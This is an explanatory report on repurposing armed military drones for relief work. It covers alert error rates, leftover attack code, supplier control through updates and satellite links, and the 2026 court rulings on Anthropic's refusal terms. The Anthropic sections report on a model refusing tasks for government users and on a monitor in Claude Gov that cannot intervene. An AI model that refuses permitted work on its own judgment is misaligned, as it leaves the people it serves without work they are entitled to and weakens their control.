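The crew receives about 118 alerts, of which 18, or about 15%, are correct. Other objects outnumber people by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. If 200 of the 10,000 objects were people, the same model would produce 180 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about 65% would be correct. A buyer who knows only the model's error rates therefore cannot tell how likely an alert is to be correct.

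This result is useful to a rescue team because someone who spends half a minute on each picture can check all 118 in about an hour, while checking 10,000 would take more than 80 hours. The two people the model missed are a bigger worry than the false alarms. The team can set the model to raise alerts on weaker evidence, which will probably find more people but also produce more false alarms. If drones dropped supplies at every alert without anyone checking the pictures first, about 100 of the 118 drops would go to the wrong place, and a heavy crate can injure anyone it lands on.

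With the same numbers, if the model were looking for fighters and a weapon engaged every alert, about 100 of 118 attacks would hit something or someone else. A crew that has to approve each attack can catch many of these errors, but only with a clear picture and enough time. An alert threshold low enough for a good search is far too low for a strike, so anyone returning the drones to military work would have to raise the threshold as well as replace the model.

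Unfamiliar terrain makes false alarms more common. If the rate rose from 1% to 5%, the crew would get about 499 false alerts alongside the 18 true ones.

### Leftover attack behaviour and mixed versions

Programmers who add a search function to a drone may leave its attack functions in place. The new version might hide the firing button but keep an old routine that flies the drone toward a marked vehicle when the radio link fails, and nobody would notice the routine until that happened.

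The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons offers a useful way to look for such leftovers. It describes a weapon by its operating states and uses a "state transition matrix" to show how the system can move between them. A simple drone might have states for patrolling, tracking, aiming, firing and returning. Hiding the button closes one path from aiming to firing, but testers have to confirm that no other path leads to firing, including after a restart or a lost link.

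Under the directive, testers must check that any later change to a fielded weapon has not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's testing director can order further tests of each new state, and a change to the matrix may require retesting the whole system. But because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, these rules may stop applying once ground crews remove the missiles, even if the new software still contains the old attack routines. Whether the law requires a new review is a separate question.

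A large fleet is also unlikely to change all at once. When version 8 arrives, some of the 200 drones will be in the air, under repair or out of contact. Perhaps 170 install it and 30 stay on version 7. The control stations and servers may also be running either version, so there are eight possible combinations of drone, station and server versions (2 × 2 × 2). The provider may have tested only the two in which all three run the same version. A station on version 8 might command a drone on version 7 to follow a survivor, and the drone would treat that person as a target because version 7 treats any object it follows as one.

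Real stations and aircraft do not always have matching software versions either, which is why Reaper crews need the upgrade package that Novelly described. The simplest protection is to block takeoff unless the drone's version matches the station's, although this could ground 30 aircraft on the worst day of a flood.

Parts that pass their own tests can also fail together. A larger recognition model might take up so much of the onboard computer's time that obstacle warnings arrive late. An old self-check might register the missing missiles as a fault and send the drone home. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* adds that attackers can exploit the connections between parts to set off faults that spread between hardware and software.

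### Undoing the conversion

After version 8 of the software replaces version 7, the provider still has a copy of version 7, and the drones still have their cameras, wiring and missile racks. Anyone who controls the signing key and the update server can reinstall the old version on the whole fleet.

People outside the manufacturer can also remove limits that exist only in software. The largest known example ran in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. In 2023 a group of Russian volunteers released "1001", altered software for drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* explains that the software removed height and distance limits and no-fly zones, and hid the drones from some detection equipment. The group installed it through more than 400 service centres and claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end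 of May 2025, a figure that outsiders cannot verify. DJI opposes military use of its products and had stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine.

Shakirov writes that nobody could restore a drone's original software once 1001 was installed, so a software change may be easy for one party to reverse and impossible for another. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that intruders broke into the servers the group used to distribute 1001, put false messages on the service centres' laptops and shut the system down. The group said the intruders had not altered the 1001 software. Military drones probably have stronger protection than consumer ones, but the UTM survey warns that someone who captures a drone can extract its secret keys or reprogram it.

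Removing the missiles makes the change much slower to reverse, because crews have to rearm each aircraft separately. Taking out the racks and their wiring adds more work and delay.

A state may want to keep missiles on its drones, perhaps so that it can recall the fleet quickly for defence. It can fit an interlock, a physical or electronic barrier that prevents a weapon's release unless set conditions are met. One example is a power switch for the missile racks that only a person on the ground can close. The switch must be independent of the drone's software, because if a program can close it, an update can too. The safety and anti-tamper rules in the Pentagon's directive do not prescribe a particular interlock.

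Neither measure stops someone from flying a large drone into a building. A drone that attacks by exploding on impact, like the one in Scout AI's test, has no missile to remove. Ground crews would have to remove its explosive charge, and engineers would have to make sure that an aircraft designed to destroy itself could land.

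## What can a software provider change, restrict or withdraw after delivery?

The company that supplies a drone's software may still be able to alter, limit or stop the drone after a ministry has bought it. How much the company can do depends on where each program runs, who holds the code and the signing key, and what the contract requires of the company. The best-documented cases involve the satellite links that Ukrainian drones use. In the latest case, nobody has established whether the company or the US government made the decision.

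### Where the software runs

| Where it runs | What the provider can do later | If the provider withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| On the drone | Change it through an update | The last version keeps working, but nobody fixes its flaws |
| On government servers | Change it if the government gives access or installs a new version | It keeps working until it needs repair or the licence ends |
| In the provider's cloud (its own computers) | Change it, refuse requests or close the account at once | That function stops |

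A drone network may run its autopilot on the aircraft, its mission planner at the ministry and the model that searches video for survivors in the provider's cloud. If the provider closed the cloud account, the drones would still fly and film, but crews would have to search the video by eye. Even software on the drone may depend on a remote server, because some commercial programs check their licence online and stop working if the check fails.

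Updates can also loosen limits. In January 2025 DJI changed its flight app for American customers so that drones they already owned were no longer blocked from entering most restricted airspace. Pilots now see a warning they can dismiss.

A company that runs a drone's satellite link can cut the connection from its own network without accessing the drone or changing its software.

### Code, models and keys

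Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and then translate it into a form that the drone's computer can run. A ministry that holds only the translated form can use the software but will find it very hard to change. If it also has the source code but not the signing key, it can write a new version, but its drones will reject it because the ministry can't sign it. The key without the source code leaves the ministry with no new version to sign. To convert its drones without the provider, the ministry needs the source code, the signing key, the tools for building and testing the software, and people who understand them.

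Engineers who have a model's weights can retrain it to recognise flood survivors, but without the original training pictures they may make it worse at what it already does well. Some buyers pay an independent agent to keep a copy of the code and release it if the provider stops supporting the product. The copy is of little use if it is out of date or nobody has practised building the software from it.

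### What the contract allows

A state may own a weapon and still lack the right to upgrade it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis for lawyers who advise defence contractors, explains that the Pentagon usually negotiates rights to the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train users. Those rights do not usually cover upgrades, so the military has often had to return to the original manufacturer, a dependence that buyers call vendor lock. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that missing data rights had limited maintenance plans for aircraft including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to negotiating data rights for AI systems.

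Turning an attack drone into a search drone is an upgrade, so a ministry with only the usual rights could keep the old software running but might need the provider's consent to add a search function.

Trope describes a standard clause in American defence contracts that strongly protects the government. It requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute, and commercial contracts seldom include it. The clause probably mattered in Project Maven, for which Google built software that labelled objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the work. Management refused, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel, although the contract is not public. Google completed the contract and did not seek follow-on work. A provider can therefore leave a military programme without breaking its contract, but the customer gets time to replace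 it.

A ministry that buys a cloud service on ordinary commercial terms, or a government that uses a service under somebody else's contract, may get no such notice.

### Influence without command

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier can shape military decisions without any formal authority over them. Their main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which went to court. They identify five ways:

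- **Policy injection.** The supplier builds its own rules of use into the model or the terms of service. A mission planner might refuse to plan a strike, for instance.
- **Version drift.** An update changes the model's errors or the requests it will accept. A new version might find more people in water but miss more people under trees.
- **Withdrawal leverage.** The supplier can suspend, narrow, delay or reprice its service. The possibility gives it bargaining power even if it never does so.
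- **Audit asymmetry.** Only the supplier can find out why the model suppressed or refused an answer.
- **Normative drift through convenience.** Staff get used to the product and gradually stop asking for things it does not do.

None of these requires bad intentions. A supplier that fixes a genuine flaw can still upset a mission that depended on the old behaviour.

Wei and Shu use "decision sovereignty" for a state's control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented fleet:

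| Element | What the state controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Whether an alert is enough to justify dropping supplies |
| Routing | Which model or person handles a task | Whether video goes to the main model or a backup |
| Version | When to upgrade, stay put or go back | Whether the fleet stays on version 7 |
| Constraints | What the system must refuse or refer upwards | Who may unblock weapon release |
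| Audit | What the system records and who can read it | Whether investigators can learn why a drone ignored a roof |
| Action | Who gives final approval | Which officer may order a strike |

The list goes further than the usual demand for a human in the loop, which mainly concerns final approval.

Their proposed remedy is to treat commercial models as replaceable parts inside a state-owned software layer. That layer would send tasks to models, apply the state's rules, keep records and hold every serious action until an authorised person approved it. If one supplier left, the state would switch to another.

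The paper is conceptual, with no experiments and no figures for cost or performance. It withholds the inner workings of its own design, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets, although it criticises suppliers for hiding how their products work. One of the two authors belongs to an institute named after that design. The five pathways are easier to assess because readers can compare them with real disputes.

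### Starlink over Ukraine, 2022 to early 2026

Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service from the American company SpaceX, since the early months of Russia's 2022 invasion. The first known shutdown over the battlefield took place around 30 September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order said that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told an engineer in California to cut coverage, and that staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Their accounts appear in a Reuters investigation, which Daily Asian Age republished as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025).

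Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official and a military adviser blamed the outage for the failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. The sources are anonymous, but people inside the company described the order and people near the front described the blackout, so the account is fairly strong. It is weakest on motive, because nobody has confirmed the three sources' belief that Musk feared nuclear retaliation by Russia.

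People often confuse this event with a story about Crimea from the same month. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. According to Snopes (2023), Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that coverage had never been on near Crimea and that Musk had refused a request to enable it. Musk later said that US sanctions prohibited service there without special permission. He had refused to extend a service rather than shut one down, though either can stop an attack. According to Fortune (2023), the refusal led US senators to ask why a businessman and not a government official had made the decision.

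In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive purposes, including drone attacks, but she gave no details.

In early 2026 SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink on drones at Ukraine's request. Russian forces had begun fitting Starlink terminals to their attack drones so that operators could steer them by live video far behind the front. On 29 January Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said he had asked SpaceX for help. According to the Jamestown Foundation, SpaceX temporarily cut off terminals moving faster than 75 km/h, because Russia's drones generally flew faster than Ukraine's. Ukraine also drew up a "white list" of approved terminals. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reported Fedorov's statement that the listed terminals worked and that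 SpaceX had already blocked Russian ones. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block, which began on 1 February, was already weakening Russian attacks on supply routes.

SpaceX had therefore shown that it could make a class of drones much less useful by changing a rule on its network. Ukraine welcomed the change in February, but in October a speed limit affected its own drones.

### The speed cap of October 2026

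Many Ukrainian drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones were losing their connection above 160 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later.

The cap mattered most for interceptors, the drones that Ukraine uses to chase and destroy incoming attack drones. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds fly at more than 400 km/h (Arhirova, 2026, *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit*). An interceptor limited to 160 km/h falls behind such a target by at least 4 km every minute. The cap also affected Ukrainian helicopters that hunt slower Shaheds, and it slowed strike drones, making them easier for Russian weapons to hit.

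Who ordered the restriction is disputed. In *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, two US officials and a Western official said that defence leaders had received a message to slow the service, at a time when Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A Ukrainian official said Kyiv had been told that the White House had made the decision. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president. President Trump denied ordering a restriction and told reporters that, as he understood it, the service was "the same as it's always been".

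Hallas (2026), in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*, reported that normal service returned on 24 October. Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, reported that the cap was back within three weeks. According to Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, a Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap, while SpaceX insisted that nothing had changed. The official's figure comes from one side of the dispute, but soldiers told Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, that the same limit was still in force in mid-November.

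Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said SpaceX had blamed a technical issue, but he did not believe that explanation. The limit of 161 km/h is almost exactly 100 miles per hour, which looks more like a setting somebody chose than a fault. SpaceX's more expensive Starshield package for aircraft has no speed limit, so its network can evidently apply different limits to different customers. Neither point shows who chose the setting, and somebody could have applied the wrong package by mistake.

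Musk does accept responsibility for a restriction on the civilian service. He accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using it for lethal attacks and said that the "loophole" was closed. By early December he still maintained that he had restricted only Starlink, and Zelensky was still complaining about a Starshield cap over occupied territory, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

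Nine US senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the October disruptions. He suggested that they ask the under secretary for policy, whose office called it a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, which oversee the SpaceX contract. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the inspector general then declined to open an inquiry. This is a severe case of what Wei and Shu call audit asymmetry. The government whose drones lost their links cannot inspect the network, and the officials who could demand an explanation have referred the question to other offices.

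Ukraine's drones kept their weapons, software and orders throughout. They became less useful for one job and gained no other, so this was a restriction rather than a conversion. It is still the closest recorded case of an outside party changing, without a state's consent, what that state's armed drones could do.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the F-35 "kill switch"

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August the Guardian and its reporting partners had revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Smith said Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and that the company had checked its own business records without reading the customer's data.

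Microsoft shut down only some of its services to Israel. It kept other contracts, including cybersecurity work, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. A customer that can move its data to a competitor's storage loses less from a shutdown than one that has built a whole system around a single company's model. The affected services did not fly drones, so the case is evidence of a provider's power over its cloud, not over aircraft.

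In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether it could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to many allies. It had not disabled any, and the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said the jet had no "kill switch". Nobody produced evidence of one.

Most F-35 buyers rely on the United States for software updates, spare parts and mission data, the files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. If the United States stopped supplying these, the aircraft would still fly at first but would become less useful and harder to maintain. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and it never delivered the jets built for Turkey. This shows that a government can withhold aircraft, but not that it can switch off those it has already delivered.

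### What a replaceable supplier costs

Wei and Shu propose testing any military system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Ukraine's interceptors did badly on this test in October. The problem was the satellite link, not an AI model, so being able to swap models would not have helped. A state that wants this kind of protection has to be able to replace every part that an outsider can stop.

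Replacements may be worse or cost more. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, told Arhirova that the unrestricted aviation package would be hard for Ukraine to afford. Ukraine was also looking at a network Amazon is building and OneWeb, owned by the European company Eutelsat. Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, found that any alternative had large drawbacks. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, reported that by December Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own networks.

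Changing companies may also leave the service under the same government's control. If the White House did order the cap, moving from SpaceX to Amazon would protect Ukraine from Musk but not from Washington. OneWeb would offer more protection from an American order but make Ukraine dependent on European decisions.

Models are easier to replace than satellites. The US Air Force's test of two rival autonomy packages on one YFQ-44A drone suggests that a state can switch models quickly if it owns the standard that connects the software to the drone. But engineers had prepared and tested both packages beforehand, and a backup model for flood relief would likewise need testing in flood conditions before anyone could rely on it.

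Performance can drop a lot even when a swap works. In the earlier flood example, the main model found 18 of 20 stranded people and raised about 100 false alarms. Suppose the backup finds 15 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,980 objects. The crew now has about 314 alerts to check instead of 118, which takes more than two and a half hours at half a minute each. Five people are missed instead of two. The figures are invented, but a ministry could measure the real ones before it needed the backup.

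The state-owned layer has drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain it, and if the ministry hires a contractor to do that, it may only shift its dependence from one company to another. The layer also has to convert every model's output into a common format, which can discard useful information. For example, if the format allows only "person" or "not a person", a model's confidence score for each object is lost.

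A sensible buyer would therefore spend most on the parts whose loss would stop a mission or release a weapon. The ministry should own weapon release, flight limits and records outright, and could rent a model that sorts photographs of damaged roofs. Wei and Shu also accept some commercial dependence, but aim to stop it from turning into control over decisions.

### When the provider's government has to agree

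A buyer with the code, the keys and a cooperative provider may still need permission from the country that exported the drones. Governments license arms exports, and often require the buyer to make promises about who will use the weapons and for what. These promises still apply long after delivery and can block a conversion that both the buyer and the provider want.

Many states fly American drones, so American law is a useful example. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a government that buys US weapons agrees to use them only for certain purposes and not to transfer them to anyone else without US consent. The purposes include self-defence, internal security and collective measures requested by the United Nations. A state that flew its own drones for a UN peacekeeping mission, with its own crews, would therefore have a good case that the use was allowed. Giving the aircraft to the mission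 would require US consent. So would donating them to a relief agency, even with the missiles removed, because the original agreement would still apply.

US export rules also cover software designed for weapons and technical help with using them. An American provider could need a licence to send a new search function to a foreign ministry, and separate approval to train a UN mission's crews. If licensing is slow, an emergency such as a flood will probably be over before approval arrives.

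Exporting countries do use these powers. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns, although Germany had bought it years before. The Swiss government cited its neutrality and its ban on supplying countries at war. An exporting country would probably be more likely to approve a request to lend unarmed drones to a peace mission, but it could still refuse. A buyer that expects to lend its drones can ask for consent in the original sale, while the seller still wants the order, and name the UN and the kinds of relief work it has in mind.

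## What have US courts decided about a provider that limits military use?

A software provider can also use its contract to restrict how a government uses its software. If they disagree about the restrictions, the government can usually buy from another provider. In 2026 the US government went further and designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the military exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Anthropic challenged the designations in two federal courts because the government had relied on two different laws. A judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

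In both cases, the judges had to decide whether a company that limits the use of its software is a security risk to the military. Neither case was about drones, but a drone's software provider can set similar limits. The software was Anthropic's Claude, a large language model. Such a model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks when people connect it to other software. Claude is not an autopilot, but in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that the military could use it to identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch a strike.

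### Two limits in a contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Most of the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it were undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

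Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

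In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the government now calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. On its face, this includes AI for drones. If a supplier accepts the language, the law is the only limit on how the department can use its AI, and the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

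### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was essential.

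Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal decisions followed on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The company received its notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

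The government relied on these two laws:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
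| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

### The department's reasons

The only analysis behind the designation that Judge Lin reviewed was Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

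Michael said the risk grew during the negotiations when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for what he called an approval role in operational decisions. He said it grew further when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press and when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander has good reason to object, because a call takes time and the company may refuse. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond those limits.

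The complaint about active operations came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software vendor. The records do not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the job was legal. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

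### The California ruling

Judge Lin's findings about access matter most for drones. Once Anthropic delivers a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Lin called the restrictions on the Pentagon's use "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

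This evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, which would normally call for caution. But the government could examine the systems itself and offered nothing to contradict their account. The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future. Lin answered that the department controls when it installs a new model, and that many defence software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

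The judge ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. She concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks by adversaries, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the records contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

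Lin also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael's memorandum was dated the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael sent his "very close" email two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The government later worked with the company on a newer model, Mythos.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had written of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before it acted. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded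 his constitutional powers.

The ruling does not require the military to buy on a provider's terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and her order does not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

### The appeals ruling

The same three judges handled the section 4713 case from the spring to the final decision. On 8 April they declined to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They agreed that the case needed a speedy decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk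 Label*, 2026).

On 25 September the judges ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended largely on two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function or use.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology industry group that opposes the ruling, quotes the majority's definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"). Neither definition requires secrecy or bad intent. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that openly restricts its product for ethical reasons can therefore be a supply-chain risk in the same legal sense as a spy who tampers with it.

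The majority also saw the facts differently from Judge Lin. The D.C. Circuit explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had stopped work for government users more than once. The disagreement over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin described one earlier refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

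Lin and the majority gave compatible accounts of Anthropic's power. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, while the majority gave more weight to the influence of Anthropic's training on what the delivered model will refuse.

The judges disagreed more directly about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument on free speech. The majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because Amodei refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. It reasoned that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and had acted only after he refused the term.

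Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from mostly the same events. The two limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the dispute became public. The timing cannot establish whether Hegseth was retaliating, because Amodei's final refusal was also his most prominent public criticism. Hegseth's language makes retaliation plausible, but he had also set a deadline for accepting the term and acted when it passed.

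The majority also rejected the complaint about notice. The 2018 law normally requires an agency to hear from a supplier before acting, but allows a delay when there is an urgent national security need. The judges held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. According to CCIA, she read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Because she found no legal authority for the exclusion, she did not rule on the free speech question.

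Henderson also warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable would count as certain to "manipulate" its product. A provider could then lose all its Pentagon work over a term that other customers accept.

The law's wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Both choices favour the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant something similarly underhand. In ordinary English, a company that openly refuses a use has not manipulated anything. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different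 threat. Frazier accepts that such statements do not decide a case by themselves, and judges differ over how much weight to give them.

### Why both rulings can stand

The courts applied different laws. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under section 4713, so Judge Lin had no power over it. The D.C. Circuit has no authority over a federal court in California, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A company that is not an "adversary" under one law can still be "any person" under the other.

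The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was judging a much broader set of actions, including the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on outside business, both of which went well beyond removing Claude from military systems. But both courts also considered why the department had excluded Anthropic, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling stops the department from enforcing Hegseth's wider ban, which would have barred a company that makes drone parts for the military from using Claude even for its payroll. Lin also rejected the president's order as a basis for other agencies to cut off Anthropic. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until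 the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

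The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample. The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

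### How the reasoning would apply to drones

Drone software could fall under either law. Section 3252 covers national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Section 4713 covers information technology more generally. The invented fleet's provider has more power than Anthropic had, because it runs the update servers and holds the signing key, so Lin's findings about a supplier with no access after delivery would not protect it.

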